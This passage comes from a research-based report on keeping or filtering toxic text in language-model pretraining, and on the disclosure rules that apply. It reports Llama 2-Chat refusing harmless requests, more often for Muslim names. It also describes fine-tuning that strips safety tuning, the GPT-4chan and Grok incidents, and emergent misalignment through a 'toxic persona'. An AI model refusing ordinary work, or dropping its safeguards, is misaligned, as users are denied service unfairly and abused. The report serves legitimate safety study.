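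Every model saw the same amount of extra text, so the amount cannot explain the difference. The result supports the broader claim that material about harm can make a model easier to train to behave safely. But unlike posts from 4chan, this material came with criticism. Lu and colleagues also measured refusals rather than abusive language.

*Safety Pretraining* also suggests that the criticism matters. A model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for one trained on raw web text. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful documents to the safest text lowered the rate to 33.6%, then adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Each step also added text, so the effect of context cannot be separated from the effect of more text.

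Results from medicine seem to contradict this, since models that had never learned medical facts could still learn to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford argue that the results are consistent, because such a model only has to notice that it is reading unfamiliar words. A model trained on text filtered for toxicity has seen most of the words in an insult, just not used as an insult, so it cannot rely on unfamiliarity. Their models also had trouble telling one removed branch of medicine from another. When they deleted whole documents instead of single tokens, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

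Larger models may not need extra toxic text to form a usable direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions for traits such as "evil" and "impolite" at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and the one for "evil" reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens. Directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. The results were much the same in a second model.

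Those early directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the directions at the end of pretraining, where 1 means identical, and the similarity rose steadily with more training. Li and colleagues stopped at 20 to 26 billion tokens, so their models were at a comparably early stage. Toxic text may only have sped up a change that longer training on an ordinary corpus would also produce. This is a guess, since nobody has varied the amount of toxic text in a longer training run.

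Developers can also suppress toxic output in ordinary models by adjusting the numbers that represent the user's prompt, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) do in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their program makes small random changes to those numbers, scores the resulting continuations for toxicity, and adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the score. It usually needs fewer than four rounds and stops once the score is below 0.5. This reduced toxicity in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, usually with a better balance between toxicity and fluency than rival methods. But the model must write many trial continuations for each answer, and Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective to measure the results.

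Better steering might also narrow the gap between clean and toxic pretraining. *CausalDetox* argues against choosing attention heads by probe accuracy, because a head can carry information about toxicity without causing toxic output. Choosing heads by their estimated causal effect reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than other methods. Li and colleagues chose heads by probe accuracy, so their clean model may have been easier to steer than their results suggest.

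Activation steering may not be the best tool. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, cite the AxBench benchmark, on which it did poorly compared with simple instructions and fine-tuning. They built control into pretraining instead. Their 3-billion-parameter model learns to rely on a description of the coming text, which it receives through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. They report that the model responds to steering more strongly than comparable open models and better withstands prompts designed to override the steering. They pretrained it on educational web pages, so a model can become easy to steer without much abusive text in its training data, although their main results concern steering in general, not toxicity.

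## What retention means for developers who adapt the model

Many companies build products on a language model that another company pretrained. They adapt it to their own tasks and standards by giving it instructions, fine-tuning it or screening what it writes. Customisability is how easily they can do this. If the original developer filters out toxic text, the model may lack knowledge that some of these companies need, but keeping the text leaves them all with a base model that can write abuse.

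### Five uses and what they require

| Use | Must the model recognise abuse? | Must it write abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments | Yes | Only to produce examples for training or testing a detector |
| Research on extremism | Yes, including coded terms | No, apart from quotations |
| Work on historical text | For some tasks | Only to reproduce what a document says |
| Fiction | To judge how a line will strike readers | Yes, for some characters |
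| Counter-speech (replying to hateful posts) | Yes, including implied claims | No |

Moderation mostly requires a model to recognize hateful text, but people who build detectors also need examples to train them on. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the hateful half of ToxiGen, which a model unable to write abuse could not have done. A researcher who studies extremists needs a model that can interpret their codes, such as the number 88 for "Heil Hitler". A model that drafts counter-speech has to recognize the conspiracy theory in a polite sentence about who "really" runs the banks.

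Historical work varies more in what it requires. Sorting old shipping notices by port requires neither skill, but correcting a badly scanned newspaper from the 1890s may require the model to restore a slur, because a milder word would make the transcription wrong. A novelist may want realistic dialogue for a bigoted character.

Most products, such as a homework tutor or a booking assistant, need a model that can respond sensibly to a rude user but never has to write abuse. Only writing fiction, transcribing speech and producing examples of abuse require abusive output. For other uses, a developer could keep toxic text in the corpus and suppress toxic output later.

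Most measurements of the performance lost to filtering are for moderation, where Longpre and colleagues found losses of about 1% to 5%. For the other four uses, the case for retention rests on what the task seems to require. Post-training can also interfere with a task, as it did when Arnett and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to score historical passages.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus

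Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 for anyone to download, both as a base model and in a version tuned for conversation, Llama 2-Chat. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering. They give three reasons for keeping toxic text:

- The model would suit more tasks, such as classifying hate speech.
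- Meta would avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the corpus.
- Llama 2-Chat would need fewer examples in safety tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output.

The earlier evidence largely supports the first two reasons, but an unfiltered corpus can be unbalanced too. Among the documents in Llama 2's corpus that contained pronouns such as "he", "she" or "they", 51% used a form of "he" and 28% used a form of "she".

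The third reason has the least evidence. Touvron and colleagues say they observed the effect in models trained on less heavily filtered text, but they give no figures. They cite Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who measured toxic output and losses for minorities but not how many examples safety tuning needs. The later experiment with 4chan posts offers only limited support. Meta also tuned Llama 2 extensively for safety. After collecting a few thousand example answers, it used about 100,000 more pieces of safety data in training based on human preferences.

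Meta estimated how much toxic text it had kept by scoring a tenth of the English documents with a version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen. About 0.2% of them scored 0.5 or more. If toxic documents are of average length and equally common in the rest of the corpus, they contain about 4 billion of the corpus's 2 trillion tokens. The share of documents containing some abuse is probably higher, because each document's score is an average over its lines.

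The next table shows how often a classifier labeled models' responses to ToxiGen prompts as toxic. Falcon and MPT are open models from other developers.

| Model | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 14.53% | 7.89% |
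| MPT, 7 billion | 22.32% | 16.33% |

The Llama 2 base models were about as toxic as most others of the time. Touvron and colleagues suspect that they did no better because Meta had avoided aggressive filtering. After tuning, the toxic output almost disappeared. Falcon had the lowest toxicity score before tuning but scored well above Llama 2 afterward, so the tuning seems to have mattered more than the base model's toxicity. The comparison does not include a filtered version of Llama 2 with the same tuning, so it cannot show whether keeping toxic text in the training data helped.

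Touvron and colleagues warn that developers should deploy Llama 2 models only after significant safety tuning. Even for Llama 2-Chat, they ask developers to test and tune the model further for each application, partly because Meta had tested it only in English. Retention therefore left a good deal of safety work to any company that started from the base model.

### Refusals that depend on a name

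Tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 2-Chat did this for only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but far more often for a set of 210 harmless requests chosen because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether this caution affected different groups equally. They wrote harmless, unfinished sentences related to stereotypes in ToxiGen, such as one about a person who "got into the plane to", and inserted names associated with different groups. Three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and the older Llama 1 each completed 1,792 of these prompts three times, and the researchers labelled all 21,504 answers by hand.

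| Llama 2-Chat model | Refusals, all names | Refusals, Muslim names | Refusals, White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 19% | 22% | 2% |
| 13 billion | 17% | 27% | 4% |
| 70 billion | 35% | 40% | 26% |

Muslim names had the highest refusal rate in every model, and White names had the lowest. (The overall rate for the smallest model looks too high, since several other groups had rates of only about 7%.) The sentences were the same for every name, so the names must account for the differences. However, the study used only a few names per group, and they came from Llama 2-Chat itself.

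Some refusals were themselves insulting. When the prompt said that John had just signed up his children for an activity, the largest model suggested an art class, but when the parent was Mohammed, it declined to suggest anything that might promote violence. Such "harmful refusals" made up 9% of that model's answers. Chehbouni and colleagues ran the same type of toxicity classifier that Meta had used, and it rated every answer non-toxic because the wording was polite. Llama 2-Chat's near-zero toxicity scores are therefore weak evidence that tuning removed its prejudices.

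Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that tuning only masks what a model learned from web text, and they call for better training corpora. Their experiment did not test that remedy, because none of the four models was trained on a corpus filtered for toxicity. Filtering could make the problem worse if it removed ordinary writing about Muslims along with the abuse. In any case, a company that builds on Llama 2-Chat inherits its refusals. The researchers give the example of a financial chatbot that refuses to deal with a client called Mohammed.

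### What changed in later Llama models

Meta did more filtering for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters that removed sites with adult content and sites ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards. Meta also counted "dirty words" to find adult sites missing from its lists. These filters mostly targeted whole sites and sexual content, so many abusive comments on ordinary sites probably remained.

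Meta also tried to reduce wrongful refusals by training the models on borderline prompts that sound harmful but are not, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Two of Meta's findings matter to companies that adapt these models. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. Safety training in English also did not carry over readily to other languages, so a company that adapts a model to a new language may have to collect its own examples.

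Developers can use Meta's guardrail model, Llama Guard, to check inputs and outputs against policies they have written themselves, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). A gaming forum and a children's charity could apply different standards to the same model. But a guardrail model cannot restore knowledge that the main model lost through filtering of its training data. Meta also reports that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

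The Llama 4 announcement mentions filtering pretraining data but does not say what Meta removed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) is similarly brief about Muse Spark, a newer model that Meta uses in its own apps. It lists data filtering alongside safety training and product guardrails. It is therefore unclear whether Meta's newer corpora contain less hate speech than Llama 2's did.

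### How adaptation can weaken or remove safeguards

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even if the new material is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received a 5.

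| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before | Llama 2-Chat 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuned models still usually avoided the most harmful responses, but a company that relied on the original model's test results would have badly underestimated the risk. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that training them to be helpful may conflict with training them to be harmless. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful responses to about 20–22%, still far above the original 5.5%.

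These results are only indirect evidence about toxic language, because the test measured compliance with harmful requests. Refusals weakened most consistently for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. *Safety Pretraining*, described earlier, also gives little reason to think that filtering the corpus would have prevented the damage.

People who want to remove safeguards can do much more damage. Qi and colleagues found that training on a few harmful examples largely undid the safety tuning of both models.

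GPT-4chan is a well-known example of a model deliberately adapted with toxic text. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 100 million posts from the 4chan board that Li and colleagues later used. His bots then posted thousands of messages on the board, many of them racist. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked access to it after researchers objected. Filtering GPT-J's original training data would probably have made little difference, because Kilcher added so much abusive text himself.

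Changing a model's instructions can be enough to make it produce hateful text, without any further training. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI publicly blamed a change to the software around the model, not the model itself. For about 16 hours, Grok had instructions not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, and it echoed extremist views in those posts. xAI apologised and removed the instructions.

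That account is xAI's own and covers only what triggered the posts. The underlying model must also have been able to write them. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether a filtered corpus would have helped, but Welbl and colleagues found that even their most heavily filtered model sometimes gave toxic responses to toxic prompts.

### Whether the effects of removal would last

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can survive later training comes from work on removing dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%.

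The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the strongest post-training safeguards.

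No published study seems to have done the same for toxicity, by pretraining a model without toxic text and then measuring how many abusive examples it takes to make the model abusive. The existing evidence is less direct:

- O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7 billion parameters each. Versions of the model trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered one. This test concerned compliance with harmful requests.
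- In the experiment with OLMo 1B, a small amount of toxic Reddit text late in pretraining was enough to make the model write more abuse, despite its heavily filtered corpus.
- Shao and colleagues changed models' toxicity substantially with only 640 short texts, although they made the models less toxic, not more.

These results suggest that a model can relearn abuse quickly, though they do not prove it. They also fit O'Brien and colleagues' speculative distinction between precise knowledge and tendencies such as toxicity.

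If that distinction holds, toxicity filtering may have its most lasting effect on the people who need toxic text for good reasons. The meaning of an extremist code is precise knowledge that few documents contain. A filter that deletes those documents could leave a moderator's model unable to recognize the code, while someone who wants an abusive chatbot could restore the insults with a little fine-tuning. Nobody has tested this. The moderator might also be able to fix the problem by adding a glossary of coded terms to the prompt, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

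### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Later training can also bring out harmful behaviour without using any abusive text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers in a narrow field, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

To find out why, the researchers broke the model's activations down into many features. They called the feature most closely linked to the change the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced the problem in the fine-tuned models. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

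This is good evidence that fine-tuning can activate a harmful character that a model has learned to represent from its corpus. We can only infer whether toxicity filtering would prevent it. The feature represents a type of person rather than a vocabulary, and such people also speak in novels, histories and court reports. Removing everything they say would delete much text that isn't abusive, but removing only slurs and insults might leave the feature largely intact.

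### Open-weight models and models offered as a service

A company that offers a model only as a service keeps control of it after release. It can screen messages, watch for misuse and reverse a bad change, as xAI did. Meta, for example, monitors live traffic to find problems its tests missed. A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot do any of this for copies on other people's computers and cannot recall them. Whoever runs a copy can leave out Llama Guard, reverse activation steering or train away the safeguards.

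The difference is smaller when a service lets customers fine-tune its models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was available only through OpenAI, yet fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safeguards too. A provider can inspect customers' training data, but this did not work well in 2023. When Qi and colleagues checked 100 harmful instructions, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 17% and Perspective flagged 4%. A provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data and test the resulting model before anyone can use it.

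Open-weight models are often easier to customise than models offered as a service. A company building a moderation tool can start from the base model and avoid the refusals that suit a general chatbot. Customers of a service usually get only the tuned model, so they may not be able to use everything it learned from toxic text.

Retention is easier to defend when the model is offered as a service, because the provider can block abusive output while customers still benefit from the model's ability to recognise abuse. With an open-weight model, developers can make fuller use of that ability, but nobody can enforce the safeguards. Filtering the training data would reduce abuse by people who use the model without modifying it, but would probably do much less to stop someone determined to retrain it. The case for filtering is therefore weaker for toxic text than for biological threats.

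Publishing a carefully tuned version alongside the base model, as Meta did with Llama 2, gives companies with no need for toxic text a safer starting point. They still have to retest the model after adapting it. Qi and colleagues note that the law at the time did not make clear who, if anyone, would be liable if a company accidentally removed a safeguard and its product then caused harm. They advise a company adapting a model for tutoring schoolchildren to invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

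## What developers disclose and what rules require them to disclose

A company that wants to build a moderation tool on someone else's model needs to know whether and how the original developer removed hateful text, but it often cannot find out. Many developers publish little about their filters, and the laws that require disclosure deal mostly with copyright and illegal material.

### Eight kinds of filtering in 55 papers

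Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters and surveyed 55 papers, mostly the technical reports that developers publish with a new model. They took the models from six public leaderboards, searched each report for words such as "toxic", "hate" and "bias", and sorted the methods they found into eight kinds.

| Method | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on established collections | BERT |
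| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a simple rule, such as links that Reddit users liked | GPT-3 |
| Quality filter | Removes pages that differ too much from a set of good text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a classifier marks as harmful | Dolma, Gemma, Qwen |
| Rules | Removes text with a word list or a similar rule | C4, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Leaves out listed websites | Falcon |
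| Human involvement | Has people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applies a policy of its own | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Some of these methods remove little abusive text. BERT's developers relied on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, and BooksCorpus contains a good deal of toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters also leave most abusive text in place.

The survey lists 37 models and corpora, some under two methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful text for ten of the models, including Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova. Two others, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to describe.

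A developer that doesn't mention filtering may still have filtered its data. The survey also contains some errors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 does mention removing erotic text from the pretraining data. The survey states that Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it, but Meta's report describes removing whole sites.

Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend towards vaguer descriptions of filtering. In their account, the first developers ignored the problem. After Emily Bender and colleagues published a well-known critique of large language models in 2021, others adopted specific filters and published them. More recent reports follow the standard documentation templates but describe the filtering only in general terms. The dates do not fit perfectly, since C4, their example of openness, came out before the critique. They also did not measure vagueness, so the trend is their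 reading of the reports. But others have noticed the same reticence. The US Government Accountability Office reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the commercial developers it interviewed gave only high-level information about their training data.

### Four accounts of a filter

Comparing Gemma, Apertus and Beam shows the difference between a full description and a vague one. Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google, Apertus is a Swiss public project, and Beam is a model released by the US company Reflection in November 2026.

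| | Dolma (2024) | Gemma (2024) | Apertus (2025) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter targets | Hate; sexual or otherwise unsuitable text | "Harmful or low-quality content" | Four kinds of discrimination, and violence | Content "not safe for work" |
| Method | Two fastText classifiers | Unspecified rules and classifiers | A classifier for each of nine languages | Unspecified automated filtering |
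| Threshold | 0.4, after a trial of 0.0004 | Not given | The highest-scoring 5% in each language | Not given |
| Check on English dialects | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Dolma's developers also published their tools and explained their choice of threshold, so another team can repeat the filtering or, if it disagrees with the threshold, try a different one. Gemma's description, as Stranisci and Hardmeier quote it, contains little more than the words in the table. Readers learn that a filter existed, but not what share of the corpus it removed or whether it mistook discussion of hatred for hatred.

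*Apertus* (2025) shows that a recent report can still be specific. Its developers released their classifiers, which they had trained mainly on the passages that Arnett and colleagues had labelled for Celadon. They also report that they did not filter code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages that they considered already filtered.

The account is detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. The developers counted a passage as toxic if its total score was above 0, whereas Arnett and colleagues left passages unchanged up to a total of 3. The labelled passages came largely from old books and newspapers, but the filter ran on modern web pages. The filter also removes 5% of the pages in every language, regardless of how many are toxic. If only 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of what the filter removes is harmless. If 8% are toxic, at least three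 eighths of the toxic pages stay. The developers give no reason for choosing 5%.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the same subject in one paragraph. The company says it removed duplicates, unneeded personal data and "not safe for work" content (usually sexual or graphic material). The paragraph does not mention hate speech. Reflection says its future filtering will also detect individual harms.

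The same report describes quality filtering at length, including how much text remained after each step. English web pages fell from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Reflection also tested whether its quality classifiers would wrongly reject well-written pages about taboo subjects. Since the company published this much about quality filtering, it could presumably say more about its safety filter without revealing much to competitors.

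### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) In the 2023 and 2024 editions, one indicator was "harmful data filtration". A company earned the point if it either described the filter it used to remove harmful content or reported that it did no such filtering.

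Under that second rule, disclosure was separate from the choice to remove or keep toxic text. A plain statement that the developer removed nothing, such as Meta's about Llama 2, is more useful to a company adapting a model than a vague assurance that the developer removed harmful content.

The indicator no longer exists in that form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the whole list and merged several data indicators into three broader ones. These cover the methods a company uses to process its data, the purpose of each method and how the company carries it out. A toxicity filter still counts as a method, and asking companies for its purpose is a step towards asking them to justify it. But the scores no longer show separately whether a company described its filter for harmful content.

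The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy. It also covered DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and they scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and Meta's score fell by 29 points. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

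### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format of this summary. The duty covers every stage of training and applies to all general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones. It took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

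Entry 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", is the closest to toxicity filtering. The provider describes in general terms how it avoids or removes content that is illegal under EU law, for example with blocklists, keywords and classifiers, but does not have to reveal business secrets. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal content. It names child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works, but not hate speech, some of which is also illegal under EU law.

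Entry 3.2 does not clearly require developers to disclose that they filter out insults, slurs and legal but hateful posts, since most of that text is lawful. Entry 3.3, which is optional, lets providers add other information about data processing. A developer that keeps all such text doesn't have to disclose that either.

Other entries may indirectly reveal sources of abusive text. A provider that scrapes the web itself must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. If a forum known for abuse was a large source, its name should appear. But the list does not cover web pages the provider took from a ready-made public collection such as Common Crawl. For those, the provider only has to name the collection, if it is large enough, and describe how it chose which parts to use.

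The Commission says that the summary may help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. To do that, they would need to know whose writing the filters removed. The template calls for providers to describe the demographic characteristics of the content they scraped themselves and, where the information is readily available and relevant, of the training data as a whole. But it has no entry for text removed by filtering.

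### How providers have filled in the EU template

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for the required summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not claim to be an official summary.

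Of the five documents, each graded on up to 242 points, Apertus's did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's scored 33% and 25%. Only 17 of the 242 points concern data processing, the section that includes illegal content, so readers can learn little about a toxicity filter from even a very good grade.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 2 August date.

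Many more summaries then appeared. Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the summaries averaged about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its summary for Grok, although the template names it.

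AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and the lab believes another 46 models lack a required summary. It gives both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades reflect the lab's reading of the template, which regulators may not share. The lab also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

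### What EU regulators and other companies can learn

The AI Act also requires technical documentation that the public does not see. Under an annex to the act, it must include how the provider cleaned and filtered its data and how it detected unsuitable sources. The provider must also record its key design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office can request all of this documentation. Companies that build on the model are entitled to less of it, but they must be told how the data was curated.

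The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, offers a standard form for this documentation. The form includes entries on data curation and on measures against unsuitable sources, such as illegal content. Signing the code is voluntary, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists filtering and cleaning the training data among possible safety measures. It requires every signatory to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not the risk of hateful output.

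For a company building a moderation tool, the right to learn how the training data was curated is probably more useful than the public summary. However, the act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation requirement unless they pose a systemic risk. Companies that adapt these models can make the fullest use of what the models learned from toxic text, but they may have no legal right to know how the developer filtered that text.

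### California's law on training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013 became law on 28 September 2024. According to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, it covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers had to post documentation of their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. Systems intended for national security and defence are exempt.

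One item on the list covers filtering. The version that the California Legislature (2024) enacted requires developers to state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and the intended purpose of those efforts. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, required "a description of" the cleaning. Because of this change, a developer may be able to comply by writing that it cleaned the data to improve quality and safety, without mentioning a word list, a classifier or a threshold.

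The Californian law goes further than the EU template in one respect, because it covers any cleaning, including the removal of lawful text. It also requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning, but a developer that removed nothing could answer "no" and would have no purpose to state.

Unlike the EU template, the law has no exemption for trade secrets. Conventus Law, a legal publication, published an argument that forcing a company to disclose them may be a taking of its property under the US Constitution. That argument is stronger against a demand for the exact filtering method than against a demand for a general statement of purpose.

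### China's limit on harmful content

China regulates the content of training data itself. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research that stays inside an organisation. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued detailed requirements for such services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced those requirements on 1 November 2025.

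Under the requirements, a developer must assess each source before collecting data from it, and should not collect the data if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy" information. The developer checks again after collection and should not train on a source that exceeds the limit. Even if a source is within the limit, the developer must filter out any such information with keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

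The 2024 document also sets a test for the finished corpus. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check must also cover at least a tenth of the corpus, and 98% of the items checked must be acceptable.

Under these limits, developers could not use posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, as Li and colleagues did in their experiment, to pretrain a model for a public Chinese service. Common Crawl is harder to judge. Mendu and colleagues found toxic content on 4.1% of its pages, just under the limit, but the Chinese standard uses different categories, which include material that undermines national unity or harms the country's honour as well as incitement to ethnic hatred and discrimination. A filter built to meet the standard would therefore remove political writing that toxicity classifiers aren't meant to find.

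National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but they influence developers in practice because many public services have to pass a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Developers show their compliance to regulators and do not have to publish an account of what they removed.

### Hateful text that is legal in one country and illegal in another

A rule about illegal content covers different text in different countries. Denying the Holocaust in public can be a crime in Germany but is lawful in the United States, where the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, with exceptions such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It does not cover sexual orientation, though many member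 states' own laws do. Text that incites hatred against gay people may therefore be illegal in one EU country without clearly being "illegal content under Union law", the phrase in the EU template.

These laws also mostly punish people for spreading hateful statements in public. They do not clearly prohibit keeping such statements in a private corpus so that a model can learn to recognise them. The EU's newest prohibitions also concern output. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content since 2 December 2026. It has no equivalent ban for hate speech.

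### Duties to remove, describe and justify

A rule can require a developer to remove toxic text, to describe what it did with the text, or to explain its choice. The rules above differ in which of these duties they impose and who receives the information.

| Rule | Remove | Describe | Justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | No, but "advisable" for illegal content | Measures against illegal content, to the public | No |
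| EU technical documentation | No | Data curation, to regulators on request and partly to companies that build on the model | Reasons for key design choices, to regulators only |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, to the public | Purpose of any cleaning |
| China's standard | Yes, including whole sources above the 5% limit | Results of checks, to regulators | No |

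Only China requires removal in general terms. The EU and California mainly require developers to describe their training data, on the theory that outsiders can then protect their own interests. This works reasonably well for a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site, but less well for speakers of African American English, because no entry in the description would show that a filter had removed much of their writing.

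The duty to justify is the weakest of the three duties. The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing it by requiring developers to record the rationale for key design choices, but the act does not specify whether keeping or removing toxic text is a key choice, and the rationale goes to regulators. A developer that keeps lawful hateful text in its corpus can probably comply with both the EU template and the Californian law without publicly explaining why.

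## What a developer that keeps toxic text should explain

A developer can publish its reasons for keeping toxic text even where no law requires an explanation. To be useful, the explanation has to help readers who face different decisions.

### Who needs the explanation

A company that adapts the model has to choose between the base model and a tuned version and decide which safeguards to add. It may also need to tell its users how the model was trained, which it can do only if the developer has explained this. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* (2023) calls on companies that run consumer services to give users easy access to a description of how the original developer trained the model.

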